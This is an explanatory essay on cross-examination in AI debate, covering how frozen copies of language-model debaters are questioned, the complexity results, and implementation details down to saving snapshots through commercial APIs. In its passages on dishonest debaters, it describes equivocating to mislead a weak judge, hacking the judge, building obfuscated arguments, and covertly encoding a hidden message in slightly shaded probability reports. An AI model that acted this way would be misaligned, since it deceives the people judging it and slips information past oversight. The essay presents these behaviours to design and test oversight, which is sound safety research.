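# Cross-examining frozen copies of language model debaters: design, cost and evidence

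## The problem that questioning a saved copy is meant to solve

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue over the answer, and a judge, usually less capable or less informed, decides who won. Training rewards the debaters for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a model trained long enough to win debates should end up giving true answers. Users could then take its opening answer and skip the debate.

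Cross-examination is an extra rule for debate that lets one debater, the examiner, question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made an earlier statement. This frozen copy has no access to anything that happened afterwards, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit the later argument. Researchers at OpenAI devised the rule in 2019 because their own debates kept failing in a particular way.

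### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

A judge who cannot follow a long argument may still be able to check one small piece of it. The case for an answer can be drawn as a tree, with the answer at the top and layers of supporting claims below it, until each branch ends in a leaf, a claim simple enough to check. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) that one debater has the tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If a capable opponent searches the tree this way and the leaf it picks is sound, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree after looking at a single path.

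The walk proceeds by recursion. At each step, the debaters pick one disputed part of the argument and continue the debate on that part alone. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number and how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and so on. Twenty halvings reduce a range of a million numbers to one, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Until then, the judge has only added and subtracted. The notation in this example specifies whether each endpoint belongs to its interval, so the debaters can't dispute where one half ends and the next begins.

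Researchers now train language models on debate games. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Google DeepMind's alignment team did this with mathematics problems that have known answers. When the team trained a single model on a model judge's verdicts, the judge's scores kept rising while the real accuracy of the answers peaked early and then fell. With debate, scores and accuracy could rise together. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) points out that strong debaters may still learn to exploit a weaker judge, because training rewards persuasion and the judge stays fixed while the debaters improve. One way to exploit the judge is to use ambiguous language, which human debaters discovered without any training.

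### One word, two meanings

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tested debate at OpenAI with human debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes the tests. One debater defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics had to decide which answer was correct.

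In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often evade questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked what would happen to the water level if an iceberg froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent replied by asking what "varying" meant and added another question. The team tried to prevent this by structuring the debates. Each debater stated a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt only with one disputed claim and the objection to it. The judge ruled on the last and narrowest round.

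That brought a different problem to the surface. A debater with 250 characters for a whole argument cannot define its terms properly, least of all terms the judge has never met. The dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument for a false conclusion Y that runs as follows:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose X has two reasonable readings, one that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks step 1, that X is true, the opponent says it meant the first reading, and if the attack is on step 2, that X implies Y, the opponent says it meant the second. Because the debate recurses into only one step, the judge has little chance to notice the switch. This trick is closely related to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when attacked.

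In a good example from the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This argument relied on two meanings of "the iceberg". To defend the claim that the water spills, the debater took it to mean the ice together with the air, but then the displacement does not change. To defend the claim that displacement increases, the debater took it to mean the ice alone, but then it doesn't follow that the water spills. Other ambiguities were also available, because "displacement" might refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" itself had two senses that differ slightly for an object with some buoyancy in air.

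Barnes and colleagues found that having the honest debater explain the switch to the judge did not seem to work reliably, even with concepts as ordinary as volume and displacement, and they expected it to work less well with unfamiliar ones. Telling judges to always penalize vagueness would not help either, because honest debaters working under the same character limits are vague too.

### A debate about primes, with an ambiguous interval

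The February 2020 write-up includes a toy debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater claims nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

The dishonest debater now has to say where its nine primes are. It claims five up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. The honest debater accepts the count for the upper half, which is correct, and objects to the count for the lower half, which has only four primes. The debate then recurses on that disagreement.

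To defend the count of five, the dishonest debater splits the range once more. It argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is right (2, 3 and 5), but the second depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If challenged on the count of two, the debater can point to 5 and 7, and if challenged on the addition, it can say that the second range begins after 5.

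Before choosing which claim to challenge, the honest debater asks the frozen copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. In the write-up's version, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition the two ranges meet without overlapping, so adding their counts is valid. But the count of two primes between 5 and 10 is false, because 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The honest debater objects to that count and quotes the definition, so the judge has only five small numbers to check.

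The copy could have answered that the range includes 5. The count of two would then be true, and the honest debater would attack the inference instead. Both ranges would include 5, so adding three and two would count it twice, and the two claims would not establish that there are five different primes up to 10.

A third possibility is that the answer changes from one copy to another. The examiner may question several copies, which cannot communicate with one another. If one copy includes 5 and another leaves it out, the examiner can show the judge both answers. The number of primes is four, not five, under any definition, so the dishonest debater can only choose where to put the error.

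### Commit or contradict

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the people running the debate save a copy of that debater, and the opponent may later ask the copy what the statement meant. Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* (December 2020) that the copy does not know which branch of the argument the debate went into. The statement marks the cut point, the moment when the copy's knowledge of the debate ends. One question and its answer make an exchange, which the opponent can quote to the judge as part of its own argument.

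A dishonest debater that expects such questions can prepare in two ways. It can settle on one meaning for X from the start, in which case every copy gives the same answer and the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. Or it can leave the meaning open and choose later. The copies then have to answer without knowing which meaning will be convenient, so they are liable to disagree with each other or with what the debater says later, and the examiner quotes the disagreement. An honest debater whose argument holds under its intended meaning should lose nothing by stating that meaning.

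Later accounts describe the same dilemma in different terms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the rule as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit, so that telling lies that depend on how the debate has gone becomes a losing strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, says the rule penalizes inconsistency between claims at the same level of an argument. For example, "X is true" and "X implies Y" are at the same level. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, does not penalize that kind of inconsistency.

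In a case as small as the primes, it would be enough to ask the current opponent a clarifying question. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that when there are only two possible readings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent means before deciding where to attack. This stops working when a term has more possible readings than can be sorted out in the time the judge has. The honest debater then has to guess early in the debate which ambiguity will matter, and the opponent can exploit any that remain unresolved. By the time the important ambiguity is obvious, the opponent can see which step is under attack and will choose the meaning that protects it. The honest debater can reply that this meaning ruins the other step, but the judge then has to return to an earlier round and compare two uses of a phrase, which is the kind of explanation that had already proved unreliable.

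A frozen copy lets the examiner wait until late in the debate, when it knows what to ask, and still get an answer from a debater that doesn't know which part of its argument will be attacked. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so the judge doesn't have to follow it until the examiner chooses to quote something.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much commitment helps the honest side of a debate. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, before a judge that saw only the few pixels they took turns revealing. With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when the liar could leave that open and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. The debaters used no language and nobody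 questioned a copy, so the results support the value of commitment in general but provide little evidence about securing it by questioning a saved copy.

### Why the rule suits models

The people running a debate can come close to returning a language model to an earlier point in it, which a lawyer cannot do with a witness. What the model knows about the debate comes from the text in its input, so they can run the same model again on only the text up to the cut point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, regard cross-examination as natural for language models for this reason. Barnes told Filan that being able to save a debater was one of the things that had made debate feel much more promising to the team, and that it enforces a consistent story.

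The 2019 team, who credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for the idea of cross-examination, worked with human debaters and so had to invent stand-ins for the copies. They argued formally that cross-examination enlarges the class of problems debate can handle. Their argument that it is useful in ordinary language was less rigorous, and they called part of it "hand-wavy".

One weakness of cross-examination is that it assumes the honest debater can find the false step once the meanings are settled. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had concluded that often it cannot, because a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that the debaters cannot find. The dishonest debater picks a value and claims that no prime factor lies below it and none above.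 One of the two claims must be false, but nobody in the debate can tell which. Cross-examination does not help, because the claims are already unambiguous and a frozen copy cannot locate the error either. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for such obfuscated arguments.

The other weak point is evasion, which had also spoiled the free-form debates. A frozen copy might reply that the question is badly framed, or that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question and, if the copy keeps dodging, quoting its evasive answers to the judge. They add that a debater that declines to affirm a claim should not be able to build on it later, because the examiner can quote the refusal. This seems right, but some questions really are badly framed, and a judge who does not know the subject may struggle to tell a fair objection from a dodge. Barnes and colleagues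 thought some dishonest strategy might defeat the rule, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency".

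## What the formal results require of the copies

The formal case for cross-examination comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them or to check an answer. Irving and colleagues connected debate to this theory by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power, assumed perfect play, and worked out which problems such a judge could then settle. Four classes matter here:

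- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone, so it describes a judge without any debaters.
- NP contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a yes answer if someone supplies a short proof. This is a judge with one adviser.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears two debaters over many rounds can settle all of these.
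- NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a yes answer in exponential time, using a proof that may itself be exponentially long.

Ordinary debate can only settle questions in PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript can work out who would win by playing through every possible debate in turn. Barnes and colleagues concluded that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that researchers expect to be much larger.

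A map-coloring puzzle illustrates where the extra power comes from. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2ⁿ regions by reporting whether any two given regions touch. One debater claims that three colors are enough to give touching regions different colors. If n is 100, the coloring is too long to write down, but the opponent can ask one copy of the debater for the color of a region and another copy for the color of its neighbor. If the copies all follow one fixed coloring and no valid coloring exists, two neighbors somewhere have the same color, and the opponent asks about those two. If they don't follow one fixed coloring, they will sooner or later give one region two colors. Either way, the judge reads a couple of region numbers and colors and runs the program once. The opponent needs separate copies because a debater who heard both questions could choose the second color to suit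 the first. If several valid colorings exist, an honest debater's copies must all use the same one.

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a polynomial-time judge who questions several provers separately can settle exactly the problems in NEXP (recounted in Natarajan and Wright, 2019, *NEEXP ⊆ MIP∗*). Those provers may all be on the same side, whereas debaters compete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain that competition matters for AI safety because it gets around a limit of the main theorems about checking a powerful prover's work. Those theorems fail when the work includes questions to a black box, and human judgment is a black box because one can ask a person for a verdict but cannot inspect the program behind it.

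In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) explains that, under a result like the one about NEXP, a person with the right judging strategy can trust an optimally playing model's answer to any problem in the class, though the person may be unable to verify it. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger's follow-up from the same month, lists debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP. One commenter objected that no physical machine can play optimally on problems this hard, so safety arguments about optimal play do not apply to the machines people will build. Another thought it was still useful to know what would happen under optimal play. Irving and colleagues call their own complexity arguments "analogies only". The proofs are most useful to someone building the rule for their assumptions about the copies.

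### A computation too long to read

Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2ⁿ steps in which each state (everything the machine holds in memory at one step) is longer than the whole debate. A dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C, and supports this by describing the state at the start, halfway and at the end. If states were short, the honest debater could proceed as in the primes example, and after n halvings the judge would check a single step.

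The judge cannot read a state, though, so the debaters can only describe states loosely. This causes little trouble in the first round, because only the midpoint is vague. The midpoint that actually follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the midpoint that would lead to C, so the honest debater asks for that bit and attacks the half that the answer makes false. One round later, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. The middle may have exponentially many readings that fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many that fit some reading of the end, even if no reading fits both. As with "the iceberg", there are far too many possible meanings to sort out by asking the opponent what it meant.

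The solution is for the honest debater to ask frozen copies for one bit of one state at a time, such as the 17th bit of the state at step 4,096. Each copy has only the context from the start of the game, so its answer can't depend on what its debater has claimed since. If the copies give one particular answer more than half the time for every bit of every state, these majority answers form a complete history of the computation. The dishonest debater has in effect committed to this history without writing it down. If the history starts correctly and ends in C, it contains at least one wrong step, and the honest debater steers the recursion to that step.

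A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it exactly. If the dishonest debater states the same bits as its copies would, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks fresh copies for that bit until one gives the original answer, then shows the judge the contradiction. Each copy gives the original answer with a probability above one half, so the chance that ten copies all give the changed bit is below 1 in 1,024.

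Besides being short, single-bit questions have only two possible answers, so one is the majority answer unless the copies split evenly, in which case they soon contradict each other. An open question such as "What did you mean by displacement?" may get ten differently worded answers from ten copies, and somebody then has to decide which differences are contradictions. This is a reason to ask real debaters questions with few possible answers, such as whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air.

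The proof also uses an earlier copy than the rule for actual debates does, one that has not been given the statement the question is about.

### What the 2023 theorems use

The debaters in the NEXP result can find flaws in exponentially large objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for more realistic debaters, so they limited the honest debater to polynomial time and gave the dishonest one no time limit. They also counted how often the judge has to consult human judgment.

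Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate with cross-examination in Definition 5.2. Both debaters and the judge can query independent copies of either debater, and these copies cannot communicate. The judge may also read selected parts of the transcript and skip the rest. The definition requires only that the copies be independent, with no mention of a cut point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would get this independence from a language model by running several copies or by removing earlier messages from its context.

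Theorem 5.3 covers any computation of T steps, some of which may consult human judgment. The debaters each do work proportional to about T log T, and the judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is. The protocol, which appears in the paper's appendix, is short:

1. One debater writes out the whole computation, step by step.
2. The other names a step that it considers wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
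3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step.

If the writer is honest, every step passes. If the final answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and the opponent finds it by running the computation itself. The debate in the paper's Theorem 5.1 has no cross-examination. The debaters repeatedly halve the computation, and the judge has to check the machine's full memory at each halving, which takes a lot of work when the memory is large.

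The protocol for Theorem 5.3 relies only on the judge being allowed to read selected parts of a written transcript, and nobody questions a copy. The transcript can replace the copies because it also fixes every answer before the opponent decides where to look. This works only if the computation is short enough to write out. A coloring of 2¹⁰⁰ regions is too long, so the opponent has to ask copies about a few regions.

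Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for human judgments that vary from person to person, and here they do use copies. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. At one step, the first debater might state that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in a certain study with probability 0.75. To continue, the debate needs a definite answer, flaw or no flaw, and neither debater should be able to choose it. They therefore flip a weighted coin together:

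1. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
2. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the answer is "flaw", and otherwise it is "no flaw".

If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, the sum is 1.17, the result is 0.17 and the answer is "flaw". The result is uniformly random as long as one number is uniformly random and the other does not depend on it, so one honest debater is enough to keep the coin fair.

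If the copy on the dishonest side has access to the 0.62 before it answers, it can force "no flaw" by giving 0.2, which makes the result 0.82. By doing this at every step, it could control the whole computation. The second debater may stop the debate at any step and call for a check, but that would not help against a first debater who rigs the coin, because the judge would compare the stated probability of 0.75 with the verdicts of actual people and find it accurate.

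The coin flip requires only that neither number be chosen with knowledge of the other, so the copies do not have to come from an earlier point in the debate. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, they replaced the copies' numbers with randomness from outside the debate. An implementation should do the same, since a computer can supply a random number without a language model.

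Theorem 6.2 guarantees that the judge in this protocol accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can shift when individual judgments shift slightly. If K stays the same as the task gets longer, the number of judgments also stays the same. But with K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge collect about 20 million human verdicts on the one disputed step. The theorem is about how the number of judgments grows, and the Lean version has different constants, so this figure is not an estimate of how many a real debate would need.

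Neither theorem depends on questioning a saved copy of the opponent, so the formal support for that rule is the older NEXP argument. That argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which sets aside the problem of arguments too large for either debater to check. Prover-estimator debate, the newer design, addresses that problem but gives up counterarguments. The UK's AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether an improved design could restore counterarguments, and cross-examination with them, without losing this advantage.

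### Cross-examination without a witness

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use "cross-examination" only for the write-and-point method. One debater performs a computation and writes down every intermediate result, and the other points to one wrong step, without anyone questioning a saved copy. The 2026 paper credits the method to the 2020 write-up and the 2023 paper, so a reader who follows the references will find the term used with both meanings.

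Debate query complexity, the paper's measure of how much a judge has to read, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The computation is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs. The name takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. This limit is 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates and 23 bits for a circuit of about a million.

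Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a walk through the circuit from the final output back to an input, in which the debaters take turns choosing the next gate. The judge reads up to one bit per layer plus one more. If the 1,024 gates formed 500 layers, the judge might have to read 501 bits. Pointing requires so many fewer bits that the debaters can apply it to the judge's own reasoning. After any debate, one of them writes out how the judge would evaluate it and the other points to an error. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the paper does not establish whether debates between real language models would behave like this.

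The formal results don't provide a reading budget for exchanges with frozen copies. A gate outputs 0 or 1, so its output needs no clarification. But a word like "displacement" can still have several meanings after a debater has written it down, and pointing to the sentence doesn't show which one the debater meant. The examiner has to settle the meaning before the judge has anything as easy to check as a gate.

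### A correct verdict can carry a hidden message

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found a different kind of gap in the 2023 protocol with the coin flips. They consider a debater that wants both to win and to convey something the judge did not ask about. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

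Holland and colleagues' debater estimates every probability honestly, then shades it slightly up or down depending on which of two hidden messages it is sending. The coins are still flipped fairly, but with the shaded probabilities, so a long series of flips carries a little information about the message. The opponent calls for a check only when a single report looks wrong. They prove that if the shading is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 0.014 of the true probability that the computation outputs yes. The information that reaches the judge grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading, until it levels off.

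With K = 1, the shading has to stay below 1 part in 2,400. At that size, the proven leak levels off only after several million rounds, so this trick poses little threat to a debate of a few dozen statements. But a debater that chooses its words and evidence has much more freedom than one that reports probabilities, and no theorem limits what it can convey through those choices.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds, which exposes shading that always leans the same way. The smallest shading this is guaranteed to catch shrinks with the square root of the window's length. Guaranteeing that it catches shading of 1/(16d) requires a window of at least 256 rounds, and the judge then needs more than 560 times as many human verdicts as for an ordinary challenge. Questioning frozen copies would not expose the shading, because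 the debater does not adapt it to later events, so every copy with the same hidden aim would shade its answers in the same way.

### What an implementation inherits

The arguments for questioning copies rest on four conditions, and real models meet some of them much better than others.

The frozen copy must be the same model as the debater that made the statement, or its answers would reveal nothing about what the debater had committed to. Operators who control the model can meet this condition almost exactly by not updating it between the statement and the question. Two runs of a language model on the same text may still differ, but the long-computation argument accounts for this by using majority answers.

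The cut point must stay fixed, so that the copy answers without knowing where the debate went. Operators can keep the later debate out of the saved text, because they decide what enters the model's input. They can't fully keep it out of the question, because the examiner writes that later. The proof still holds because its questions contain only a step number and a bit number. A question in ordinary language can reveal much more about what is in dispute.

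The third condition, that copies must not communicate, is the easiest to meet. Separate runs of a model have no channel between them unless the operators provide one, such as shared files. Copies of one model can still agree without communicating, just as two friends separated in a city may both think of waiting at the main station. Commitment requires this kind of agreement, but because copies can agree this way, ten matching answers are evidence of consistency, not of truth.

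Real models are furthest from meeting the fourth condition, that the debaters can predict each other. In the long-computation proof, the honest debater knows how copies of its opponent would answer every possible question, because the two debaters are copies of each other and have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may be the same model, but they argue for different sides under different instructions, and neither sees the other's private reasoning. An examiner can estimate an answer by asking several copies, but only for the few questions it thinks to ask, so it may never ask about the part of the argument that contains the error.

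Training could make prediction even harder. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If a team settles on rock, its opponents will predict it because they think the same way, but teammates who choose at random will fail to match two times out of three. Barnes and colleagues think such a game has no equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy, and they expect that training on it could be unstable. An honest debater should be under less pressure, because its copies can agree on the truth and lose little if the opponent predicts their answers.

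## Which context the questioned copy receives

A frozen copy answers from the text its operators give it, and published descriptions of cross-examination differ on how much of the debate that text should include. In some, the copy reads everything up to the end of a round, while in another it reads none of the debate. The iceberg argument shows how much this choice matters.

### One log cut at two points

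Suppose debater A argues that water spills out of the tub when the air escapes from the iceberg, and debater B disagrees. A's log might look like this:

| Entry | Written by | Content | Early cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators | The question, the rules, A's side, and a notice that B may question saved copies of A | included | included |
| 2 | A, in private | Reasoning about how to argue for a spill | included | included |
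| 3 | A | The iceberg's displacement increases, and so the water spills | included | included |
| 4 | B | Objection: the spill does not follow from the increase | left out | included |
| 5 | A | Contests the objection | left out | included |
| 6 | Operators | The next round deals only with this objection | left out | included |

B asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" in entry 3 counts the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. A copy made with the late cut has context showing that B is attacking the step from displacement to spill. Counting the air protects that step, so the copy answers "ice and air". The current A would have given the same answer, so B gains nothing by asking a copy.

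A copy made with the early cut doesn't know where the attack will come, so it cannot tell which answer is safe.

Let p be the probability that a copy made with the early cut answers "ice and air". The probability that n separate copies all give that answer is pⁿ. If A is undecided (p = 1/2), the chance for five copies is 1 in 32. A can raise p to 1 by settling on that meaning before writing entry 3, but then B hears the answer and attacks the displacement claim instead. With the late cut, A gets the convenient answer every time without having settled on a meaning beforehand. The cut therefore has to come before anyone chooses which branch of the argument to debate.

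If it can, B should also question the copies before choosing which step to attack. Otherwise, B may spend the round attacking the step to the spill, only for the copies to agree on "ice and air", which makes that step sound. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this in their rules for human debaters by letting a surprised examiner return to the point where the term first appeared and choose a different branch. Operators of models could do the same by restoring both debaters to that point.

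### Five places to cut

The detailed rules from 2019 use the early cut, in which Barnes and colleagues copy the debater directly after it wrote the text in question, whether an argument, a set of objections or an answer in an earlier exchange. A follow-up question therefore goes to a copy that has just given the previous answer and can still read it. The copy has everything the debater had when writing, plus the statement itself, so the examiner can hold it to what the words meant. If the operators cut one entry sooner, before the statement, the copy will not have written that statement and might write a different one.

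An informal outline of the rules in the same write-up gives the example of using the version of the debater from "after the end of the first round". A round in that outline includes the objections and each debater's decision to concede or contest them. The examiner can therefore ask this later copy why it contested an objection, a question the earlier copy could not answer. But the objections in the later copy's context may influence how it explains its own statement, and if B raised only one, that context reveals the target before anyone formally picks a branch. The outline may differ from the detailed rules only by an accident of summarizing, and the detailed rules are safer to follow where the two conflict.

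Attaching each snapshot to a statement is better than going back a fixed number of moves, such as two. A fixed number works when the disputed statement happens to be the last thing the debater wrote before the point where the copy is taken. Otherwise, the copy has either seen some of what followed the statement or not made the statement yet.

The start-of-game copies in the long-computation proof are given only the question and the side they must argue, so the examiner can ask them only about the subject of the debate. This suits the proof, because a bit in a computation has a value whether or not anyone has mentioned it. In the iceberg debate, the examiner could ask whether the trapped air adds to the iceberg's weight, but not what "displacement" meant in entry 3. An honest debater with limited time may not have thought about details like the trapped air before the debate began, so its copies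 could contradict each other without being dishonest.

An examiner can get around part of this by including the missing fact in the question as an assumption, as a discussion under the 2020 write-up shows. One of the team explained there that the meaning of a debater's text is whatever a snapshot of the writer, taken when it wrote the text, would say in answer to questions about it. The example was a question whose meaning depended on what the opponent would recommend for dinner. The snapshot would not know whether that question amounted to "should I eat potatoes tonight?", but it could say whether the two questions would be equivalent if the opponent recommended potatoes. In the same way, B can ask an early copy whether displacement would increase if the air counted as part of the iceberg.

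Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest an arrangement that uses less compute, in which operators query the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context. The examiner then has to paste the disputed statement into the question. The copy interprets the statement in its ordinary sense, much as an outsider would, and misses any special definition that A worked out before writing. If the operators also remove A's instructions, the copy has no side to defend and may say that the water does not spill. That answer is useful evidence about the debated question, but it does not commit A to anything.

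The early cut is therefore the best default for questions about meaning. This recommendation is based on reasoning, because the 2019 team did not report a comparison of cut points.

### What the snapshot contains

A snapshot should reproduce A's own input up to the cut, which is not the same as everything that had happened by then. It includes:

- **Model version and settings.** A provider may update the model behind a product name, and training changes a debater's weights (the numbers it learned). Operators need to keep the exact weights or finish the questioning before the next update. The settings include the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the amount of reasoning allowed.
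- **Instructions and assigned side.** The notice that copies may face questions belongs here from the start. If A learns about the questioning only after its copy is restored, A had no reason to prepare consistent answers.
- **Public messages**, in the order and format in which A received them.
- **Private reasoning**, including any notes A kept for itself.
- **Tool results.** Operators should save what a search or calculation returned, because a repeated search may return something else.
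- **Earlier exchanges that A had seen.** B questions copies outside the main debate, so A may learn of an exchange only when B quotes it. An exchange that B had kept to itself until the cut does not belong in A's snapshot.

Saving this as text is enough because operators can discard a model's internal state and recompute it later by running the same tokens (words or pieces of words) through the same weights. This works because, as Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the tokens processed so far determine the internal state of a standard model with fixed weights. It is safest to store the tokens themselves, because the software that converts messages into tokens may leave out old reasoning or insert the current date.

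The recomputed state may differ slightly from the original. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order, depending on what else they are running, which changes the last digits of the result. This may change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses, but it should rarely change the choice when one word is much more likely than the others.

Sampling makes a bigger difference. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so ten copies asked the same question will give practically the same answer. Their agreement is evidence that A had settled on a meaning only if the copies are sampled with some randomness.

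The whole procedure takes three short functions:

```
save(debater, statement):
    return snapshot with
        model     = exact version or stored weights
        settings  = temperature, reasoning level, length limit
        tokens    = debater's input so far
                    + private reasoning behind the statement
                    + written definitions, if the rules require them
                    + the statement itself

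restore(snapshot):
    copy = new run of snapshot.model with snapshot.settings
    load snapshot.tokens into copy
    leave tool descriptions as they were, but block new tool calls
    return copy

ask(snapshot, question, n):
    repeat n times:
        copy = restore(snapshot)        # fresh run, no shared memory
        answer = copy's reply to question
        record question, answer and save(copy, answer)
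    return all n answers
```

Operators call `save` as soon as a debater finishes a statement, before that debater receives the opponent's reply. Follow-up questions are possible because `ask` also calls `save`.

### Restoring private reasoning through commercial interfaces

A laboratory that runs its own model can save every token. Outside experimenters often have to use a company's API. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let them send private reasoning back to a model but not read it.

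According to OpenAI's developer guide, the interface returns reasoning as encrypted items without the text. To restore a copy, an experimenter can refer to the stored response that contained the disputed statement, or replay the complete history with its encrypted items. The `all_turns` setting, the default for the GPT-5.6 models, puts reasoning from earlier turns back into the model's context, while `current_turn`, the default for older models, leaves it out. An examiner's question begins a new turn, so under `current_turn` the copy doesn't receive the reasoning that led to the disputed statement. Each response includes the setting that was in effect, and experimenters should record it. Reasoning also does not carry over from one model family to another.

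The Claude interface returns either a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty field. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning comes with either one, and the experimenter sends this copy back unchanged. Several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, don't allow reasoning to be switched off, so a restored copy will also reason again before it answers. Some models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer, so an examiner should ask what a phrase means rather than what the debater was thinking when it wrote it.

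Anthropic's interface now also returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a piece of Claude's private reasoning have changed since Claude produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes this check as a defense against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since August 31, 2026.

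An early cut should pass this check, because it removes only what came after the statement. Deleting earlier debate messages (as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest), replacing A's side with a neutral instruction, or removing A's tools would fail the check if the reasoning that followed is kept. If experimenters tell the interface to drop that reasoning, the request goes through, but the copy loses part of its snapshot. The pseudocode therefore leaves the tool descriptions in place and blocks new calls.

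Sharing snapshots is harder still. On four of these models (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can use it. If another research group replays a published log, the interface drops the reasoning without returning an error. The group would then be questioning copies that differ from the originals, and might not notice.

The same thing can happen with older models. AWS's *Extended thinking* says that the interface automatically ignores Claude's reasoning from previous turns, so a restored copy has only the public record, even if the experimenter sends the reasoning too. Experimenters who want such a copy can also leave the reasoning out, since Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that the interface accepts a history without it.

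For a first experiment, a model with downloadable weights avoids all of these problems. The experimenter can read the private reasoning, keep or delete it, and rerun exactly the same tokens years later.

### Whether there is a settled meaning to recover

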